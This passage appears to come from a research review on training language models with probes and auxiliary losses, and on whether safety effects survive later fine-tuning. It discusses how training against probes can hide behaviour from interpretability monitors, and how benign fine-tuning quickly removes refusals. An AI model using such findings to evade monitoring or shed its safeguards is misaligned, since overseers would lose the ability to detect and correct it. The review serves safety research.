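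New probes could still detect toxicity in every model trained with a probe. In the fine-tuned models, the probes used in training lost a little accuracy, and new probes did about as well as in the model trained without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered all the scores together and mostly kept their order, much as happened in *Honesty Is a Race* without any penalty.

The penalty also had very little effect on behaviour. The rate fell from 38 to 35 per cent, a difference of three responses out of 100 in a single run. The training data consisted of toxic comments, so the main loss trained the model towards what the penalty discouraged. The penalty was also coarse, because it scored only the average activation across each batch of comments.

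DPO on response pairs chosen by a probe cut toxicity by about a third, and probes still worked well afterward. Surprisingly, probes scored worst after DPO on pairs chosen by the text classifier, which doesn't use activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. I expect this to be hard to confirm from these runs, because the DPO loss contains only the text of the responses, whichever tool chose them.

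 The difference would have to come from which pairs each tool picked.

Older probes, which are also linear, still scored 0.866 at that layer, so the new probes' score of 0.770 can't mean that toxicity had become unreadable there. More likely, the new probes had too few toxic responses to learn from, since only 11 per cent were toxic by then. With one run per condition, some of the gap may also be chance. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic processing or left it in place while making the answers polite. An erasure test would help to distinguish these possibilities.

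### Rewards from a hallucination probe

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a reward on a larger scale. Working at Goodfire, they trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked factual claims in Gemma's answers and graded Gemma's attempts to retract or correct the false ones.
2. The team trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate these judgements.
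3. During reinforcement learning, one probe flagged doubtful claims, and Gemma chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each one.
4. Other probes, running on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplied this score by ratings for legibility and relevance.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had judged everything.

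The complete system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model, but most of that reduction depends on probes that keep running after training. The trained model on its own accounts for 10 points, and these did not come from saying less, since it made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training. Another 35 points come from inserting retractions and corrections while the model writes, and the remaining 13 come from the claims that these repair. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account, reports that inserting them reduced hallucinations by 24.9 per cent even with the untrained model. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any blind spot it has affects both.

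The team also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate retractions or corrections, based on either the original model's activations or the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it comes from one seed and 360 training steps, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point".

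A probe can be accurate and still work badly as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, found that a linear probe could identify correct Countdown solutions almost perfectly in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. But the model's performance collapsed when the probe became part of the reward.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

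Researchers keep some data out of training so that the model's score on it is reliable. Critics of training on internals want to reserve interpretability for testing in the same way. They would train on behaviour, then look inside the finished model for signs of lying or scheming. Goodfire cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that discusses this plan.

The objection to breaking the separation dates back to at least 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes (2026) quotes him in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, along with Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output because, to catch misbehaviour, developers need the tools that show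 how the model reached that output.

Byrnes thinks that both are right about straightforward versions for language models. He makes an exception for a system modelled on the brain that stores beliefs and desires separately. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain turns a belief into a reward. That reward changes what the person wants, but it doesn't directly rewrite the belief. Byrnes later cautioned that if the detector misses a response by chance, the reward can still make that response more common. This caution also applies to probe rewards.

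Nanda disputes the critics' starting point, arguing that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a proxy but forbid the use of internals. Internals might even be the better proxy for some goals, such as training a model to do the right thing for the right reasons rather than only because it knows it is being watched.

One commenter on Nanda's post answered that the order matters, because a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, while one who trains on the activations and then sees no more bad behaviour has nothing left to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also doubts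 that there is much to protect yet, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust.

Nanda's other main argument is that gradient descent will keep working against an intervention if defeating it is the only way to do well on the main task. If a harmless solution fits the data about as well, the intervention only has to make the model favour that solution, as in the example of sorting by colour or shape. Nanda cites concept ablation fine-tuning as partial support. The results above fit his argument loosely. Wehner and Fritz's penalty opposed its training data and achieved little, while Gemma could always earn its reward by admitting a mistake. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the point.

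### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire calls its programme "intentional design". Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire instead wants to see what a model would learn from each training example, described by labelled features, and to choose which of those lessons the model keeps. A person could give the instructions in ordinary language, or a second language model could make the choices by following a written constitution. Goodfire concedes that naively training against a probe makes the probe unreliable. It aims to avoid "fighting backprop" by offering gradient descent another way to fit the data instead of blocking the one it is taking.

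To keep an independent check, Goodfire suggests guiding training with tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and examining the finished model with slower, more thorough ones, such as activation oracles. Goodfire acknowledges in the essay that many of these tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, so they may fail together. It also says any such scheme would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

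Some critics worry less about the research than about who will buy it. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and one commenter could not see how investors would earn that back unless the company helped train frontier models. Nanda thought this plan unlikely because there are only about five possible customers, and each could work out the methods itself.

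Nanda also thought that frontier developers would find it a "massive pain" to add internals to their training systems, and so would do it only for large gains. One commenter disagreed and asked why a developer couldn't simply run a probe after each response and use the score in reinforcement learning. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", because it requires either probing during generation or running the model a second time. Another commenter thought that the work would take a few days at most and that regularly retraining the probe would not be much harder. Someone else noted that a reward model with a linear head is already much like a probe on the last layer. If they are right, the difficulty of the work will do little to prevent early adoption, at least of probe rewards.

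### What would settle the dispute

Most of these disagreements are about facts, and fairly ordinary experiments could test them.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a probe spoils it | Train matched models with and without the penalty, then apply the same frozen probe to both | A clearly lower AUC with the penalty |
| The damage spreads to other tools | Test new linear probes, non-linear probes and activation oracles on the same two models | The other tools also get worse |
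| Rewards do less damage than gradients | Use one probe both ways until the behaviour has fallen equally | New probes work better after the reward |
| Retraining the probe does more damage than freezing it | Compare the two at the same reduction in behaviour | New probes work worse after regular retraining |
| Shaping generalisation asks less of a method | Apply one penalty to data that a harmless solution fits and to data that it doesn't | The penalty holds up only on the first dataset |
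| Held-out tools are worth protecting | Audit models with planted flaws, with and without access to internals | Auditors with access find more flaws |
| Frontier developers would find it hard to add | Build it into a full-scale training system | Long delays, high costs or unstable runs |

The first two experiments need an independent measure of behaviour. This is easy to get for toxicity, which is visible in the text. Deception matters more, but researchers would probably have to introduce it themselves to know whether it was still present.

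No experiment can settle who should have to produce the evidence. One commenter predicted that developers will use any method that helps unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and called that burden of proof "completely unreasonable and inverted". Nanda agreed that measuring the danger is a high priority, but he worried more about ruling out a promising line of research on untested assumptions.

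## Tests of what survives later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models released by other developers on medical questions, legal documents or their own code. They don't have the discarded heads and have no reason to want them. Fine-tuning is a harder test than switching an objective off partway through training, because it changes the data and often the main loss, while training after a switch-off usually continued with both unchanged. Some directions in which the loss was flat may therefore become steep, and the developer who chose the auxiliary loss can't know in advance which ones.

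Researchers have rarely tested whether the effects of an auxiliary loss survive later fine-tuning. The clearest case is representation rerouting, whose effect disappeared quickly. The other evidence comes from planted behaviours, ordinary safety training and changes to the pretraining data or the reward. These aren't auxiliary objectives, but they suggest how long different effects of training last.

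### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning on a single subject can change a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the seven models they came from, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

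The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

They then translated these averages into words with a tool that maps activations to tokens. Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations also made a model write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, the cake model produced baking instructions when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

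In a test of how much the traces reveal, an agent based on GPT-5 tried to guess the purpose of each fine-tuning. When it had the traces and could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad purpose in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

In three models, the team replaced the part of the activations along the trace with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse, so the models were using the trace. In two of the three, predictions on ordinary web text got better. The models had apparently learned to favour their fine-tuning subject whatever the text was about, which is a form of overfitting.

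Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the mixed data, the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks chosen directions during training, did little to reduce the trace.

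This is only indirect evidence about persistence, because the web text was used during fine-tuning, not after it. But if removing a trace improves predictions on ordinary text, further training on ordinary text should remove it. The same would apply to any trace left by an auxiliary loss, if that trace worsens performance on the main objective.

The traces also complicate a common safety test, in which researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model to check whether their tools can find it. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, and fine-tuning on a somewhat broader field left a partial one. A tool that finds planted flaws may therefore be detecting an artefact of narrow training, and could miss a flaw that arose naturally.

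### Harmless data and the loss of refusals

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when no one intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and for Llama-2-7b-Chat it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. When they added 500 safety examples to the GPT-3.5 data, the share rose only to 19.7 per cent.

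Newer open models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either updating all the weights or training only an adapter. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two runs. In the rows marked "extra", the models were first trained on about 10,000 additional examples of refusals.

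| Model | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, extra | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, extra | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With 100 examples, the collapse took only 25 updates. The additional refusals gave little protection, much as a larger λ in the one-weight example moves the starting point without slowing the decay. However, the training was harsh enough that a company would notice its model was broken. Llama's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 per cent after 5,000, which is close to guessing. The models trained with adapters, a method closer to what a careful developer would use, kept most of this knowledge but still lost refusals as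 the data grew.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusal also depends on the kind of data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each version for 200 steps. In the adapter runs on the seven main models, two sets of general instructions typically raised compliance with harmful requests by 22 points, and a set of programming instructions raised it by 15. Medical exam questions and school mathematics mostly changed it by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points.

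It is hard to predict which fine-tuning examples will do damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites 2024 work that attributed the damage to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. That is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' runs, in which mathematics data was mostly harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives rival explanations for the loss of safety: safety training may affect only the first few tokens of an answer, it may affect only a small set of weights, or the far larger amount of pretraining may pull the model back toward its earlier behavior.

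Conflicting gradients are not a sufficient explanation either. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data, and more than half of harmful requests still succeeded. As in the experiments on auxiliary losses, the cosine between gradients is a poor predictor of harm.

### Erased, moved or no longer used

A refusal rate can't show whether later fine-tuning removed the feature behind the behaviour, moved it to another direction, or left it intact but no longer affecting the output.

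An early warning about confusing these cases came from a training-only objective. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg tried to train text classifiers whose activations would not reveal demographic facts about the author. An extra head learned to predict the attribute, and the trunk received that head's gradient with the sign reversed, so that it minimised

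$$L_{\text{trunk}} = L_{\text{main}} - \lambda L_{\text{head}}$$

The head's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the trunk's activations still predicted the attribute well above chance. Training can make a particular head fail just by changing how the trunk encodes the attribute, without removing it. Later training can make an old prediction head fail for the same reason.

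Later fine-tuning can produce the same illusion with no adversary involved. Cao and colleagues therefore used both old and new probes. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original chat model, and then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, where the model computes the first token of its answer. For each probe they calculated

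$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

where s̄ is a probe's average score for one kind of request. A retention of 1 means that the two kinds are as far apart as before. The table gives medians for the 84 versions whose compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points ("weakened") and the 54 others ("kept").

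| Probe | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Answer start, weakened | Answer start, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe for harmfulness | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for harmfulness | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Old probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The harmfulness feature survived at the end of the request in every version, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. It weakened at the start of the answer, but new probes recovered almost half of the loss, so part of the feature had only changed direction. The length probe is a useful control because it shows that fine-tuning disturbs the start of the answer in general. Harmfulness faded less than length in versions that kept refusing harmful requests, and more in versions that didn't.

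Even at the start of the answer, the old probes still ranked almost every harmful request above the harmless ones, with an AUC of at least 0.981. This is compatible with a large drop in d', since a fall from 10 to 3.8 still leaves an AUC above 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed. But the old cutoff missed 39 per cent of harmful requests in the typical weakened version.

The pattern fits the one-weight example. Harmless data provide almost no gradient against a feature for harmful requests, but every training example changes how the model begins an answer. The feature was less well preserved on requests from other collections, where its retention at the end of the request was 0.84 in the weakened versions. Cao and colleagues also note that models encode harmfulness before any safety training, so the surviving feature may come from pretraining. In that case, its survival is not evidence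 that the effects of safety training last.

Being able to decode the feature also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models still use it. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer starts. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97 per cent of the preference for refusing. This is less informative than it looks, because copying those activations nearly amounts to copying the answer. Only a rescaling and a fixed conversion into token scores follow the final layer.

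Brief retraining is another way to look for a hidden feature. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work in which Jain and colleagues call this "revival". On that view, fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around an old capability, and a little further training removes the wrapper.

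Fast recovery proves that something survived only if a model that never had the safety training learns more slowly from the same examples. Guo and colleagues came closer to such a control by making two fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with an apology. This cut the success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model trained with 10,000. An apology makes refusal more likely in almost any model, but the difference between these two suggests that the larger number of safety examples had left an effect that ordinary answers didn't show.

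### Interventions at different stages

O'Brien and colleagues intervened before any unwanted feature could form, by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For comparison, they used representation rerouting to scramble the activations on the same subject in a model trained on the full data.

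They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' knowledge of the hidden subject did not increase, but rerouting quickly stopped working. This is the most direct evidence here on how durable a training-only loss on activations is, and it is unfavourable. A clever attack can't explain the result, because the data had nothing to do with the hidden subject.

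Models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove a subject resisted deliberate retraining on it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards added after pretraining consistently fail within several hundred steps. Filtering is a limited comparison for auxiliary losses, because later training has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning, whereas a feature added by an auxiliary loss can fade if later training doesn't reinforce it. Filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, a weakness that rerouting partly covers.

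In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10 per cent of a model's pretraining documents. Each reflection judges the preceding text by a written constitution. They trained their main models, which had 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. One received the reflections throughout pretraining and another received the same ones only in the final stage, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing.

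Before later training, the model with early reflections chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 points less often than the model with late ones. The team then trained all the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores on values fell for every model, but the models with early reflections still scored higher. All the models lost much of their resistance to harmful requests, whatever the timing of the reflections, and the success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent.

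The lead is encouraging, but the researchers ran the training for each version only once and measured values by the probabilities that a model gives to fixed options. They also had to change the scoring after the chemistry training because the models could no longer answer with a single letter.

In a better-controlled test from the same paper, the team removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the fine-tuning data that turned the models into assistants. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21 per cent of the usual rate, on average, while the model without reflections never cited them. Something specific from pretraining had therefore survived fine-tuning, although the remaining examples still cited other articles and so maintained the general habit of citing the constitution.

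Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data restored both values and resistance. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports a stronger effect in small networks that had learned rules of conduct from people. When later training rewarded only finishing the task, networks that kept replaying their earlier experience almost never broke the rules, while those without replay broke them more than 99 per cent of the time within five exposures to each situation. Replay is a sensible safeguard, but it brings back the old objective, so it can't show that an effect lasts without that objective.

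Developers can also intervene later, during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI with rewards for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in 5 per cent of its data. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.08 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.07 on a set of questions about alignment, compared with 0.36 and 0.46 for a model without the reinforcement learning. Its medical answers worsened almost as much as the other model's on one health test, by 0.31 compared with 0.35.

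The traits may not be the cause, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench good behaviour whatever the reward. Their other experiments used a matched model trained with ordinary rewards, and fine-tuning that model on the same bad advice would show whether the traits made the difference.

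| Intervention | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens on the missing subject | Substantial resistance |
| Reflections throughout pretraining | 60,000 chemistry examples | Lead on values kept, resistance to attacks lost |
| Rewards for beneficial traits | Bad medical advice | Small falls on two of three general tests |
| Extra refusal training | 100 harmless examples, 25 updates | Most harmful requests succeed |
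| Representation rerouting | Harmless encyclopedia text | Effect soon lost |

The table is weak evidence that earlier interventions last longer, because each row has a different model, goal and kind of later training. Only the two versions of synthetic persona pretraining differ solely in timing, and in that comparison early training protected values but not refusals.

### Designing a fair durability test

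A fair test of whether an auxiliary head gives a language model a lasting feature needs at least three versions of the model: one trained with the head, one trained without it, and a placebo version whose head predicts shuffled targets. All three should see the same data in the same order. Developers should tune the learning rate separately for each version, because an extra loss can change the effective rate.

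*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) is a good example to follow for the fine-tuning stage. It uses five random seeds, and each seed draws a new sample of training data that all the versions share, so a difference between versions can't come from a lucky sample. It tests 420 harmful prompts, plus 350 harmless ones to catch models that refuse everything. A model from another family grades the responses. Searching for stock refusal phrases would miss some refusals, and the number missed would depend on the style each model picked up in fine-tuning.

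The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Remove the heads, save the trunks and measure the feature in each one.
2. Fine-tune copies on several kinds of data: general text, harmless instructions, a narrow task, and examples that work against the feature. Run the narrow task both alone and mixed with general text, so that its trace doesn't swamp the result.
3. Update all the weights in some runs and only an adapter in others. Keep any replay of the original objective in a separate condition.
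4. Save the model after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Refusals can collapse within 25, while filtered models held out for thousands, so a single stopping point would miss one or the other.
5. Use at least two learning rates. Directed change depends on the rate and random drift on its square, so the two can produce different orders of decay.
6. At every saved point, apply the old probe, train a new one at each layer, and include a control task with random labels.
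7. Erase the feature and measure the damage to the output, compared with erasing an equal amount of random information.
8. Switch the auxiliary loss back on and count the steps each version needs to reach the original level.

The result should be a difference between versions, because features can also grow or fade in the model that never had the head. If m(n) is any of these measurements after n updates, then

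$$G(n) = m_{\text{with}}(n) - m_{\text{without}}(n), \qquad R(n) = \frac{G(n)}{G(0)}$$

Suppose new probes start at 90 per cent accuracy on a model trained with the head and 70 per cent on one trained without it, and after 1,000 fine-tuning updates the figures are 80 and 75. The first model has lost ten points, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so R is 0.25 and three quarters of the head's effect has gone. If both models start near 100 per cent, accuracy can't show the difference between them, and d' is a better measure. R is meaningless if the initial gap, G(0), is no larger than the variation between seeds.

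Together, the measurements distinguish cases that look the same on a single score. Each column below compares the version trained with the real head against the other two.

| New probe | Erasure | Retraining | Likely state of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | More damage | Faster | Present and used |
| Better | No difference | Faster | Present but no longer used |
| No difference | No difference | Faster | A remnant that the probe can't read |
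| No difference | No difference | No difference | Erased, as far as these tools can tell |

If the old probe fails in the first two rows, the feature has moved. Training three versions with five seeds each requires 15 trunks, which is affordable for models with a few hundred million parameters but not for the largest. O'Brien and colleagues and the synthetic persona pretraining team have both released their models with matched baselines. Researchers could try the probes, erasures and retraining on those models before paying to train new trunks, but with one run per version they could not estimate the variation between seeds.
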